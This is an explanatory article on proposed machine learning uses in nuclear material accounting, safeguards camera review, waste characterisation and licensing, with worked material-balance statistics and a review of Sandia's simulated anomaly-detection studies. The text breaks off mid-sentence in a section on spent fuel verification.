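# Machine learning in nuclear materials accounting, radioactive waste and licensing: proposed uses and the safety questions they raise

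## The decisions at stake and the kinds of machine learning proposed for them

In machine learning (ML), developers fit software's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. Nuclear operators, laboratories and regulators have tried or proposed ML for many tasks, some of which inform judgements with legal weight: whether any nuclear material is missing, what a package of radioactive waste contains, and whether a company may build or operate a nuclear facility. Most ML for these judgements is still research on simulated data. By 2026, though, nuclear inspectors in the European Union had an ML tool for reviewing camera footage, and staff at the US nuclear regulator had ML text tools.

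### The fuel cycle

The nuclear fuel cycle is the path of uranium from the mine to final disposal. A conversion plant turns uranium ore concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to the level needed for fuel. That level is usually 3% to 5%, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into pellets and stacks them in metal rods, which go into the reactor in bundles called fuel assemblies. In the reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium. Operators later remove the spent fuel, which is highly radioactive, and store it.

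Countries differ in what they do with spent fuel next. A reprocessing plant dissolves it and separates out the uranium and plutonium, which can go into new fuel. The United States does no commercial reprocessing. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last updated its page *Stages of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, in December 2020, no reprocessing plant or federal waste repository held a US licence, so spent fuel stayed in interim storage. Britain used to reprocess spent fuel and still stores recovered uranium and plutonium.

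The difficulty of detecting missing nuclear material depends on its form. In reactors and fuel stores, it sits in assemblies that inspectors can count and whose declared contents they can check. In enrichment, fabrication and reprocessing, it is a gas, powder or liquid that staff must measure, always with some error. They then draw up a material balance to compare the amount that should be in the plant with the amount measured. Reprocessing plants are especially demanding. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues point out in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards* (2021) that detecting a diversion there often requires destructive analysis (laboratory analysis of samples) at many places across the plant.

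Waste arises all along the route. Tools, clothing and pipes pick up radioactive material by contact, and a strong neutron source can make solid objects radioactive all the way through, as happens to the graphite in some reactor cores. Waste producers then have to establish what each item contains, a task known as waste characterisation. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *What is radioactive waste?* describes how they consult records of where the item came from, measure its radiation, send samples to laboratories and interpret the results. This is expensive, so producers have to choose which wastes to assess first. Records for old "legacy" wastes are thin, so measurements matter more. Sites use the results to decide how to handle, package, store and dispose of the waste, so a wrong estimate can cause mistakes at any of these steps.

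A company needs a license before it builds or runs any of these plants, and it has to make its case for one in documents that can run to thousands of pages.

### Who answers for each judgement

The operator, the company or public body that runs the site and usually holds its licence, is responsible for keeping the material accounts, characterising the waste and writing the licence application. Regulators check this work and can reject it, but they do not take it over. Using software does not change the operator's responsibility. If it submits a model's estimate of the plutonium in a drum, it answers for that estimate as it would for a technician's.

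National nuclear regulators oversee more than safety. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) distinguishes safety, security and safeguards. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. Security means protecting against theft and deliberate releases of radiation, and safeguards prevent the military use of nuclear material, mainly through accounting. Different bodies often regulate the three, but in Britain the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates all of them for civil nuclear sites, as its *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Environment Agency sets out. In the United States, the NRC regulates the stages of the fuel cycle. At new fuel plants, NRC staff inspect construction and let the company hold nuclear material only once they are satisfied with the safety controls. Canada's counterpart is the Canadian Nuclear Safety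 Commission (CNSC).

International inspectors also check for missing material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards in 192 states to verify that nuclear material in peaceful use is not diverted to weapons, according to Madden in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community, also carries out inspections in the EU.

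Waste also involves environmental regulators. A new nuclear power station in England needs both a nuclear site licence and environmental permits. ONR issues the licence, a legal document that names the licensee and fixes the number and type of installations on the site. According to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, ONR grants it once the site has a robust safety case, the documented argument that the facility is safe enough, and can show that it controls its hazards. The licence has no end date. The Environment Agency issues the permits. According to its *Nuclear sites*, they limit waste disposal and discharges to air and water, and require the operator to use the best available techniques to keep down both radioactive waste and discharges. The agency's *Nuclear site radioactive substances regulation (England)* states that licence holders may still need a permit to receive or dispose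 of radioactive waste.

ONR regulates the storage of a waste drum on the site, and the Environment Agency regulates its disposal. If an ML model estimated the drum's contents, both regulators would have reason to ask how accurate the estimate was, for different purposes and possibly with different tolerances for error.

Sources disagree about whether the present rules can cope with such models. Verma and Williams argue that ML is spreading through the nuclear sector largely without governance, and that it could bring new kinds of failure and erode the skills of operators and regulators. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and judged the framework generally sufficient, with some areas in need of clarification. It published that review in October 2024, a month after issuing a joint paper of principles with ONR and the CNSC. The two positions are partly compatible,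 because a rule can apply to a model before anyone has worked out what evidence would satisfy it.

### Four kinds of model

Developers build an ML model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. They then measure the model's errors on examples they held back, the test data. Most of the nuclear proposals use one of four kinds of model.

A regression model outputs a number. For example, it might estimate how much caesium-137 a waste drum holds from the drum's gamma spectrum, which is a detector's gamma-ray counts at each energy. Each gamma-emitting radionuclide gives off rays at characteristic energies, so the spectrum carries information about the drum's contents, although shielding and overlapping signals make it harder to interpret. Developers often simulate the training spectra because they then know the right answer for each one. *Machine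 learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), which applies the idea to traces of very small nuclear tests, cites good results from models trained on simulated spectra. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review, describes work on simulated data for another task, checking whether a spent fuel assembly matches its declaration.

Statistical methods can outperform ML at such work. *Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification* (2025) compared ML models with a statistical method that treats the whole spectrum as a mixture of known radionuclide signatures. On simulated data, the statistical method identified radionuclides better in all three scenarios and estimated their quantities accurately, while the ML estimates were less satisfactory. The study still recommends ML as an alternative for identification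 when the measurement conditions are uncertain. An old drum with poor records meets that condition, but the recommendation does not extend to measuring how much of each radionuclide is present.

A classifier outputs a category. Safeguards cameras take pictures inside nuclear facilities between inspections, and inspectors later review them for undeclared movements of material. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, describe a tool that classifies each image as showing relevant activity or not. A general-purpose vision model, already trained by other developers, turns the image into a compact numerical description. A small classifier, which inspectors train themselves on labelled examples from the same camera, then assigns the category.

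An anomaly detector flags whatever departs from normal. It suits the search for missing material because a classifier would need records of real losses as examples, and these are scarce. *Enhancing Nuclear Safeguards with Time Series Sketching-Based Nuclear Material Loss Tracking* (Huang, Evans and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts the next reading for every monitored part of a reprocessing system. A large difference between the predicted and actual readings counts as a possible loss. *Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation in the AGN-201 nuclear reactor digital twin* applies another detector to a digital twin (a running computer copy) of a research reactor. In a simulated contest between an attacking and a defending team, it detected six significant anomalies without any labelled examples. Faulty sensors also produce anomalies, so somebody has to find out the cause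 of each one.

A large language model (LLM) is an ML model that is trained on text and generates text in reply to a prompt. On its own, it can produce a fluent answer that isn't based on any document. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to reduce that risk. If a licensing reviewer asks how the agency treated a certain type of backup pump in earlier applications, the software searches a chosen set of documents, picks the passages closest to the question and adds them to the prompt. The LLM writes its answer from those passages, and the reviewer can check the answer against them. The search can still pick the wrong passages, and the LLM can still add a claim that the passages do not support. NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, an inventory from January 2026, lists a tool of this general type, SimplifAI, under the heading "Text Retrieval and Generation".

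The NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, reviewed in November 2026, uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI under an executive order of 29 September. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new name refers to the same technologies.

### When the data in use differ from the training data

A good test score is evidence only of how a model performs on data similar to the test data. A model trained and tested on runs of the same plant simulation may score very well, but that score doesn't show how it will perform in a real plant, where sensors drift and operators change their schedules. This difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift.

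For the camera tool, Casado-Coscolla and colleagues deal with this by training a separate model for each camera and each area of interest, because objects and activities vary so much between facilities. This makes the training images more like the ones the model will process, but new images will no longer resemble the training set if someone moves the camera or the operator introduces a new design of transport container.

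A similar problem arises with text, because a drafting tool whose document set predates a rule change can quote its sources accurately and still be wrong about what the law requires. US licensing rules changed repeatedly in 2026. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor licensing rules, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought might be the most consequential in a generation. On 22 October it finalised a separate rule that lets reactor applicants use test data and analyses from federal demonstration projects (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*).

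### How far each use has come

The table sorts the main proposals into four levels. In a simulation study, the data come from a computer model of a plant or detector. A trial on real data uses measurements, images or documents from actual projects, but no decision depends on the result. In a pilot, the intended users try the tool on a limited scale, and in routine use it is part of their normal work.

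| Proposed use | Kind of model | Maturity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting losses in a reprocessing plant | Anomaly detector | Simulation study | Huang and colleagues; Shoman and colleagues |
| Checking spent fuel against its declaration | Regression | Simulation study | *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* |
| Reviewing safeguards camera images | Classifier | Between pilot and routine use | Rollout to Euratom inspectors, May 2026 |
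| Estimating radionuclides from gamma spectra | Regression, classifier | Simulation study | *Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification* |
| Drafting licence applications | LLM | Trial on real data | One test case, March 2026 |
| Finding and summarising documents inside the NRC | LLM with retrieval | Routine use, by the NRC's own listing | NRC inventory, January 2026 |

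The camera tool has the strongest evidence of use outside the laboratory. Its developer, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that it can cut the number of events needing close manual review over six months from 700 to 11. The Centre says the tool still catches everything that matters but gives no miss rate with that claim, and for safeguards the miss rate is more important than the reduction in review. The IAEA reported in 2025 that AI was helping it review surveillance footage.

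In a drafting trial that drew much attention, a team from the US Department of Energy and its partners used an AI platform to turn a reactor's preliminary safety analysis into a 208-page document in the format of an NRC application. According to department figures reported in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, this took one day instead of the usual four to six weeks. The output was a draft, and *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* (Smith, 2026) notes that it listed information still missing from a full application. Funding has followed, and *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership between Microsoft and the department that aims, among other things, to cut licensing paperwork at national laboratories.

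The NRC's inventory counts a tool as deployed if the agency is "actively" authorising or using it, so the label gives little indication of how much staff rely on the tool. In January 2026 the inventory still listed ChatGPT and Gemini as pre-deployment. In June Basia Sall, the agency's deputy chief AI officer, said that AI was shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). She was describing her own agency's programme, and faster reviews are not evidence that the reviews are as thorough as before.

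The simulation studies have not moved beyond simulation partly because nobody can remove plutonium from a working plant a few hundred times to measure how often an anomaly detector detects the loss. Image classifiers and text generators are easier to check, because an inspector can look at a camera image and say whether it was classified correctly, and a reviewer can compare a generated paragraph with its source.

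## Finding missing material in plants that process it in bulk

In a reprocessing plant, dissolved plutonium moves through columns, evaporators and tanks, and the only sign of a loss may be a small discrepancy between measurements at different points. Most ML proposals for such plants aim to find that discrepancy with cheaper measurements than those inspectors rely on now.

### The material balance and the test for a loss

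At regular intervals, the operator closes the accounts for one area of the plant and calculates the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no loss, the material balance would be zero. Measurement errors scatter it around zero even when nothing is missing. Because the balance adds up many measurements, the scatter roughly follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), and the standard error, σ, measures the curve's width. If somebody removes L kilograms, the curve keeps its shape but its centre moves from zero to L. Testing for loss means judging from a single balance which of the two curves it came from.

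The inspector makes this judgement with an alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller losses but raises the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of an alarm when nothing is missing. Shoman and colleagues note that regulations often fix this rate at 5%, which puts the threshold at 1.645σ. The detection probability, or the chance of an alarm when L kilograms are missing, is Φ(L/σ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a detection probability of 95%, the loss has to be 3.29σ, twice the threshold.

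The most important loss to detect is a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Whether a plant can detect a loss of that size depends on how much plutonium it handles. A plant that reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel handles more than 10,000 kg of plutonium a year, according to Cipiti and Shoman's *Use of Machine Learning with On-Line Monitoring Systems for Reprocessing*.

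If the yearly figure is 10,000 kg, about 833 kg passes through each month. Suppose the standard error of the monthly balance is 0.5% of that, or 4.2 kg. The alarm threshold is then 6.9 kg, and the smallest loss that the test would detect 95% of the time is 3.29 times the standard error, or 13.7 kg. A loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm only about 61% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the operator would have to reduce the standard error to 2.4 kg, about 0.29% of the monthly flow. The table repeats the calculation for larger errors.

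| Standard error, % of monthly flow | Standard error, kg | Smallest loss detected 95% of the time, kg | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 2.4 | 8 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 13.7 | 61% |
| 1 | 8.3 | 27 | 25% |
| 5 | 42 | 137 | 7% |

The test in the bottom row is nearly worthless, because an alarm is almost as likely when nothing is missing (5%) as when a significant quantity is missing (7%). Cipiti and Shoman state that a one-month balance needs measurement uncertainties below 0.5%. That fits the table, although at exactly 0.5% the probability of detection would still be well below 95%. Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 2*, a software tutorial with simulated plant data, lets users explore the same effect.

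### Why some errors average out and others do not

Safeguards statisticians divide measurement error into two parts. Shoman and Burr (2021), in *Impact of Safeguards Measurement Errors on Deep Neural Networks*, write the usual model as

M = G × (1 + S + R)

where M is the measured amount and G the true amount. R is the random error, which differs from one measurement to the next, like the chance variation in how many gamma rays a detector counts in a minute. S is the systematic error, which stays the same for as long as the instrument keeps its calibration.

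Suppose the month's 833 kg passes a measuring point in 100 equal batches, and each measurement has a random error of 1%. Each measurement is then off by about 0.083 kg, some too high and some too low. These errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of batches and comes to 0.83 kg, or 0.1% of the flow. A systematic error of 1% pushes all 100 readings in the same direction, so the total is 8.3 kg, slightly more than a significant quantity. Splitting the flow into 400 batches would halve the total random error but would not reduce the systematic error.

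Systematic error also grows with the size of the plant. With the same 0.5% standard error, a plant handling a tenth as much plutonium could detect a loss of 1.4 kg with 95% probability.

A material balance compares input and output measurements, so it is sensitive to differences between the instruments' calibration errors. If both instruments read 1% high, most of the error cancels, but if the input instrument reads 1% high and the output instrument 1% low, nearly 17 kg appears to be missing each month. This kind of mismatch turned out to be the main obstacle for machine learning.

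### Testing a series of balances

Closing the balance more often can reduce the error in kilograms. A single yearly balance with a 0.5% standard error would be uncertain by 50 kg, and it would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if the loss were about 165 kg or more. A theft in January also might not show up until December. But more frequent balances create more chances of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years.

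The monthly results aren't independent either. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so if staff overestimate it, the first balance comes out too low and the second too high. Analysts remove this link with a transformation called SITMUF (standardised independent material unaccounted for), which subtracts from each balance the value expected from the earlier ones and puts the remainders on a common scale.

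They then apply Page's trend test to the series. The test keeps a running total of deviations beyond a small allowance, resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. A thief who takes a little each month may never set off an alarm in a test of a single month, but the running total keeps growing. Sandia National Laboratories compared its ML models with this traditional method, Page's test on the SITMUF series.

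### Laboratory analysis and the proposed alternative

Destructive analysis is the most accurate way to measure plutonium in solution, but a large plant needs many samples, and shipping them to the IAEA's laboratory takes too long. Shoman and Cipiti's *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Nuclear Safeguards* describes how this led to a laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, at considerable operating cost to the agency. The IAEA has long wanted to do without such laboratories.

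Non-destructive assay measures radiation or heat from outside a pipe or vessel and can run unattended, but it is not very accurate. Shoman and Cipiti give an uncertainty of 5% to 10% for plutonium content determined from gamma rays. A balance with errors of that size would fall at or below the bottom row of the table.

Plants also collect process data such as tank levels, flows and temperatures. Level gauges are accurate to about 0.1%, so if somebody drains solution from a tank without replacing it, an ordinary balance of total mass will show the loss, and Cipiti and Shoman see no need for ML there. Substitution is harder to detect. If somebody replaces plutonium solution with the same mass of something else, such as uranium solution, the tank level stays the same, and until now inspectors have relied on laboratory samples to find the change.

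The argument for ML is that a substitution should be easier to detect than to measure. A gamma detector may be poor at measuring how much plutonium a tank holds, but the substitute is unlikely to emit the same gamma rays as the original material. A drop in one peak of the spectrum, or a change in the ratio of two peaks, may be clearly visible. A model fitted to normal operation could monitor many such signals at once and flag unusual combinations.

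Shoman and Cipiti concede that an alarm from their method does not show how much material is missing, and that the method does not provide a transparent material account, an issue they wanted to take up with the IAEA. In *Use of Machine Learning with On-Line Monitoring Systems for Reprocessing*, Cipiti and Shoman suggest a more modest role for the model, signalling when inspectors should take samples. They also propose that the software display the spectra or tank readings that contributed most to an alarm, so that an inspector can see where to look. Used this way, ML would reduce the number of laboratory samples, but inspectors would still need a laboratory.

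### A simulated plant as the source of data

Sandia, a US government laboratory, began this work after a study of AI for safeguards in the 2018 financial year. In *Machine Learning for Unattended Safeguards Monitoring*, Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2020) say the work is meant to help the IAEA apply safeguards while keeping inspectors in place. Data from real plants are expensive and hard to obtain, so the researchers used Sandia's Separation and Safeguards Performance Model, a computer simulation of whole plants.

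The version used in most of these studies simulates a plant that uses PUREX, the standard process for separating uranium and plutonium from dissolved spent fuel with a solvent. It tracks each element and isotope through the tanks, columns and evaporators. To simulate instrument readings along the way, the researchers add random and systematic errors to the true values. They can also simulate a diversion at chosen points. The fuel entering the plant varies at random from run to run, as it would in practice. This makes a diversion harder to detect, because a change in the gamma signal may only reflect a different batch of fuel.

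In the 2021 study by Shoman and colleagues, each run covered 6,480 hours (270 days), about one operating year. Each data set contained about 100 runs. For most locations, the models received hourly values for five isotopes: caesium-134, caesium-137, europium-154, americium-241 and plutonium-241.

These values were masses with errors added. Computing tens of thousands of full gamma spectra would have taken too long, and the researchers argued that mass was a reasonable stand-in because the gamma signal is proportional to it. This simplification probably makes the models look better than they would with real measurements. An earlier paper by Cipiti and Shoman, *New Approaches in Process Monitoring for Fuel Cycle Facilities*, listed several ways in which real gamma measurements depart from this ideal. Caesium tends to mask the other signals in spent fuel, and both the container and the material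 itself block many of the gamma rays from inside.

### The one-class support vector machine

*Unattended Monitoring and Machine Learning for Safeguarding a PUREX Reprocessing Facility* (Shoman and Cipiti, 2019) gave the first detailed comparison for the PUREX plant. A neural network fitted to normal operation predicted the next output reading from recent inputs. A one-class support vector machine then tested whether the gap between prediction and measurement was normal. This algorithm draws a boundary around normal data that encloses a chosen share of the points, say 95%. Because a few normal points always fall outside, the system raises an alarm only when many do so within a short time.

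As with other anomaly detectors, the developers gave neither stage any examples of theft, an approach known as unsupervised learning.

The test case was a substitution just after a mixing tank, where detection is difficult because solutions from different fuels blend. The table gives the share of runs in which each method detected the loss of one significant quantity, by how long the removal took. In the third column, each instrument had its own calibration error, while in the last column the input and output instruments shared one.

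| Duration of the removal, in balance periods | Page's test | ML, separate calibration errors | ML, shared calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 62% | 27% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 14% | 87% |
| 2 | 26% | 17% | 74% |

With separate calibration errors, ML did better than Page's test only on the fastest removal. When the thief took two significant quantities, both methods caught every fast removal, but when the removal was spread over two balance periods, Page's test caught 90% and ML 52%. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 112, so chance could explain differences of a few points, but not the large gaps.

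The network's predictions failed because the input and output instruments had different calibration errors. The network used only the input readings, so its predictions carried the input instrument's error but not the output instrument's. The predictions therefore always differed from the measured output, even when no material was missing, and the system had to tolerate differences of that size. A loss of 8 kg from a monthly flow of 833 kg is just under 1%, about the size of the calibration errors in the simulation.

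Shoman and Cipiti proposed solving this with cross-calibration, in which staff would calibrate the input detectors with a reference source in a fixed position, then use that calibration to set the output detectors with the same arrangement. Both sets of detectors would still be wrong by up to about 1%, but by the same amount. With this change, machine learning detected at least 74% of the single-quantity losses and all of the larger ones.

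The comparison with Page's test was uneven. The researchers did not recalculate Page's test with cross-calibrated instruments, which they left for future work. The ML model covered only a small part of the plant, while Page's test covered the whole balance area. However, Page's test used slightly better measurements, with about 0.7% uncertainty compared with 1% for the model. The study therefore gives strong evidence that cross-calibration helps this kind of model, but only weak evidence that the model beats the traditional method.

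### Neural networks for the whole balance area

A year later, Shoman and Cipiti (2020), in *Advances in Machine Learning for Safeguarding a PUREX Reprocessing Facility*, extended the predictions to the entire balance area and applied the same 1% random and 1% systematic error to every measurement in both methods. They also replaced the support vector machine with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random until each point is isolated. Unusual points take fewer splits to isolate, so the number of splits measures how normal a point is.

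With separate calibration errors, the results were worse than before. When one significant quantity was removed over one, one and a half, or two balance periods, the networks detected 7%, 4% and 5% of the losses, while Page's test detected 62%, 22% and 23%. If the networks' false-alarm rate was 5%, as in the group's later work, they would have raised about as many alarms with nothing missing.

With cross-calibration, the networks detected 99% to 100% of the losses for every duration. Shoman and Cipiti recalculated Page's test under the same conditions, and its detection rate also rose, to 74%, 45% and 33%. So part of the gain came from better instruments rather than ML, but the networks still detected far more of the losses than Page's test did.

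The fullest account is the 2021 journal paper by Shoman and colleagues. A single network for the whole plant would not train well, so they divided the area into three parts. For the separation columns, they gave the network 200 hours of input history. The plutonium evaporator releases its product in separate batches, so they matched each batch to the solution that had gone into it. Old and new solution mix in the buffer tank, so they had to add the tank level and a running average by hand. An isolation forest combined the prediction errors from all three parts, and the system raised an alarm if enough recent readings looked abnormal, for example 10 of the last 15.

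The researchers compared the ML method with Page's test in four loss scenarios of increasing difficulty, under nearly identical conditions. The ML method did better under ideal conditions, but with separately calibrated sensors it did worse than Page's test and very poorly in most scenarios. Page's test gained little from cross-calibration here, whereas in the 2020 results cross-calibration had doubled its detection rate for a removal over one and a half periods. The researchers' explanation is that the networks compare signals from different places and so are sensitive to mismatches between sensors, while the traditional balance is sensitive to error in general. It is unclear from the two studies how much of the networks' advantage would remain if the traditional test also had the best available calibration.

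### What had to be put right first

Shoman and colleagues created these ideal conditions by leaving practical barriers out of the simulation, most importantly calibration. All the simulated sensors had exactly the same error. A real calibration procedure would leave some difference between them, and even 0.3% of the monthly flow is 2.5 kg.

The baseline was trained on 100 simulated operating years, each with a different sequence of fuel. As the researchers reduced the training data, detection of the harder losses fell sharply at certain points. Each of the two stages needs its own data, so a system they described as trained on 10 years would use 20. A shortage of data affected the evaporator network much more than the network for the columns, and the researchers did not fully understand why.

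The third barrier was the alarm rule. Many combinations of window length and number of abnormal readings give a 5% false-alarm rate, and the choice among them changed detection of the most abrupt loss by 23%. The rule is also sensitive to small changes in the model. If an alarm needs 30 abnormal readings in 50 hours and a slightly weaker model produces 27 on average, most of the alarms disappear.

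The researchers also left out ordinary disturbances. When they simulated a temporary upset, such as a small leak, the prediction error rose as it should but did not return to its earlier level afterwards, so the model would have been less able to detect a later theft. A lasting change, such as a failed sensor, had a similar effect. Retraining the model on the plant's new behaviour to fix this is risky in safeguards, because if somebody is already removing material slowly, the model would learn to treat the loss as normal. Shoman and Cipiti noticed a related problem in 2019 when they considered correcting calibration errors with a running average, which a long abnormal event could distort.

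A model that works in one plant may not work in another. Shoman and colleagues did not test this in depth, but they expected poor results even in a second PUREX plant, because equipment and layout differ between plants.

### Adding known examples of theft

A supervised model learns from labelled examples, in this case simulated runs with and without a loss. It can look directly for signs of theft, while an unsupervised model looks only for departures from routine. However, it may miss any method of theft that the examples don't include.

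Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2020), in a conference abstract with the same title as the 2020 slides, proposed combining supervised and unsupervised methods. The supervised part would cover a few known routes for removing material whose use would have serious consequences, and the unsupervised part would cover everything else. The abstract gives no detection rates for the combined system, and the 2021 journal paper left out supervised methods, so it is unclear whether the combination kept the strengths of both.

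A related study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, is more informative. *Neural Assessment Of Non-destructive Assay For Material Accountancy* (Grimes, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most LLMs, trained on hundreds of runs from the Sandia simulation, both normal and with diversions. The transformer predicted the movement of material through the plant, and large departures from the prediction counted as signs of diversion. On runs held back from training, it often did better than Page's test using sample results. It might do worse on kinds of theft that were not in its training set, and the later enrichment work gives reason for caution.

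### Why measurement error limits the networks

Calibration errors degraded the performance of neural networks more than that of traditional statistics, and Shoman and Burr argue that this is because neural networks need a lot of data. No plant could supply enough from one measurement campaign, so developers would have to pool several. Each campaign has its own calibration and therefore its own systematic error. That error is a constant offset within one campaign, but across many it looks like extra scatter, so the pooled data spread more widely than the data from any single campaign.

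The network then learns to reproduce this wider distribution, because minimising its average squared error amounts to fitting a bell curve to the training data. A given loss is harder to detect when the curve is wider. Shoman and Burr illustrate this with curves that have standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4. For a loss of three units, the formula given earlier puts the probability of detection at 91% with the narrower curve and 69% with the wider one. Traditional tests avoid much of this drop in detection because they work on one data set at a time, with a single set of calibration errors, and because SITMUF explicitly allows for measurement error.

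Shoman and Burr conclude that unsupervised networks of this design are guaranteed to perform worse than traditional methods when developers pool campaigns in this way. In their conference abstract, they write more cautiously that the results "suggest" networks cannot outperform established statistics with standard training methods. The limit applies to this design and this way of gathering data. It doesn't contradict the good results with cross-calibrated sensors, because the simulation there removed the mismatch that the argument depends on. Shoman and Burr suggest other ways around the limit, including simpler models, methods that need fewer examples, and experimental procedures to control the calibration errors.

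Simulated training data would avoid pooling because the developer can choose the calibration errors, but it would introduce distribution shift between the simulation and the real plant.

By November 2021 the Sandia researchers had become doubtful about ML themselves. In slides for an NRC workshop, *New Approaches Utilizing Process Monitoring Data and Machine Learning*, Shoman and Cipiti (2021) judged that ML in materials accountancy "appears to be less promising" than ML for images and text. They called for more research into whether workable approaches exist. The journal paper, published the following month, predicted that ML would complement the traditional system for the time being.

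### Pyroprocessing and enrichment

Pyroprocessing separates spent fuel in molten salt with an electric current. Destructive analysis may be difficult in pyroprocessing plants, which makes them hard to safeguard by ordinary accounting and makes methods based on other data more attractive. In an early simulation, Cipiti and Shoman replaced some of the product with depleted uranium. They could not distinguish the altered product's gamma spectrum from those of normal batches because the fuel varied too much. Before using any ML model, they drew on knowledge of the process to divide the peaks in the product by the same peaks in the salt it came from, and one ratio stood out clearly.

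Shoman and Cipiti then applied a one-class support vector machine to simulated pyroprocessing data. They fitted it to 75,000 normal observations and showed it could detect a slow substitution. It classified the data as normal in some of the 100 runs per scenario, and they left the detection probability uncertain. They also acknowledged that the training set was far larger than a typical plant could collect before start-up.

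Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *The Power of Priors*, tested whether a supervised model can detect losses unlike the ones in its training data. They simulated a gas centrifuge enrichment plant with readings of the kind that an existing online monitor collects, such as pressure and temperature. They trained a classifier on one of three loss scenarios and tested it on all three. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is not a detection probability, because it combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of losses detected.

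A classifier trained on the first scenario learned only that pattern of loss, scoring 0.99 on the first scenario, 0.02 on the second and 0.00 on the third.

Shoman and Honnold then trained the classifier on deliberately unrealistic losses, spread evenly or at random over the plant. When trained on small, even losses at every location, it scored 0.45, 0.76 and 0.49 on the three scenarios, a clear improvement given that it had seen none of them in training. However, its score on data without any loss fell to 0.89, from 1.00 for the classifier trained only on the first scenario, which suggests more false alarms. Other artificial data sets worked better on the first scenario but failed on the third.

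When the researchers shifted some of the normal readings in the simulation away from their true values, performance hardly changed, because the classifier gave those readings little weight. Simulated training data may therefore only need to be accurate for the readings the classifier relies on, if the developers can identify them. A later overview of Sandia's work, *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024), still describes the approach as preliminary and in need of validation. The overview also covers pebble bed reactors, whose fuel circulates as small balls. ML detected the expected anomalies there, but they changed the gamma readings so much that ML might not be needed to detect them.

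### Recent work and the lack of plant data

The detector that Huang and colleagues published in 2025 works on the same principle as the Sandia networks but adds a step to locate the loss. A model that interprets images and text uses the plant's flow diagram to order the suspicious readings from upstream to downstream, and the system takes the first as the likely place of the loss. Huang and colleagues report that the system identified and accurately located previously unseen types of loss, and they consider it suitable for use within a digital twin. The Sandia studies suggest checking whether each simulated sensor had its own calibration error before relying on such a result. If the sensors did not, good detection rates are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a plant where staff calibrate sensors one by one.

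Some researchers have used real process data for a narrower task. *Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring* tests whether ML can monitor the chopping of nuclear fuel for pyroprocessing at Idaho National Laboratory, using three sensors near the equipment that record vibration and sound. Such a system could help inspectors check that the equipment ran when the operator said it did, but it does not measure how much material passed through.

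In 2019, Shoman and Cipiti listed tests under real-world conditions as future work. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested an ML loss detector on the material balance of a working reprocessing or enrichment plant. A trial could begin without removing any plutonium. Running a detector alongside the existing system for a year of normal operation would show how often it raises false alarms with real sensors, calibration errors and disturbances. Researchers could then add simulated losses to the recorded data.

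## Checking spent fuel, camera images and records for signs of diversion

Spent fuel accounts for most of the nuclear material that safeguards inspectors verify (Rossa and Borella, *Use of machine learning models for the detection of fuel pin replacement*, 2019). Inspectors can count its assemblies, and a count has no measurement error, so one missing assembly is a clear discrepancy even in a store of thousands. Material balances are instead used for plants that handle material in bulk. According to the IAEA's annual report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency routinely evaluates them for all such plants with more than one significant quantity of nuclear material.

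A count doesn't show whether each assembly is complete. An assembly of a common design for pressurised water reactors holds 264 fuel rods, also called pins, and somebody could replace some of them with dummies. To check for this, inspectors measure the radiation from an assembly or the light it produces in the water of the storage pond. They usually have time to measure only a random sample. If r of the N assemblies in a pond are incomplete, and the inspector measures n of them with an instrument that always recognises an incomplete one, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

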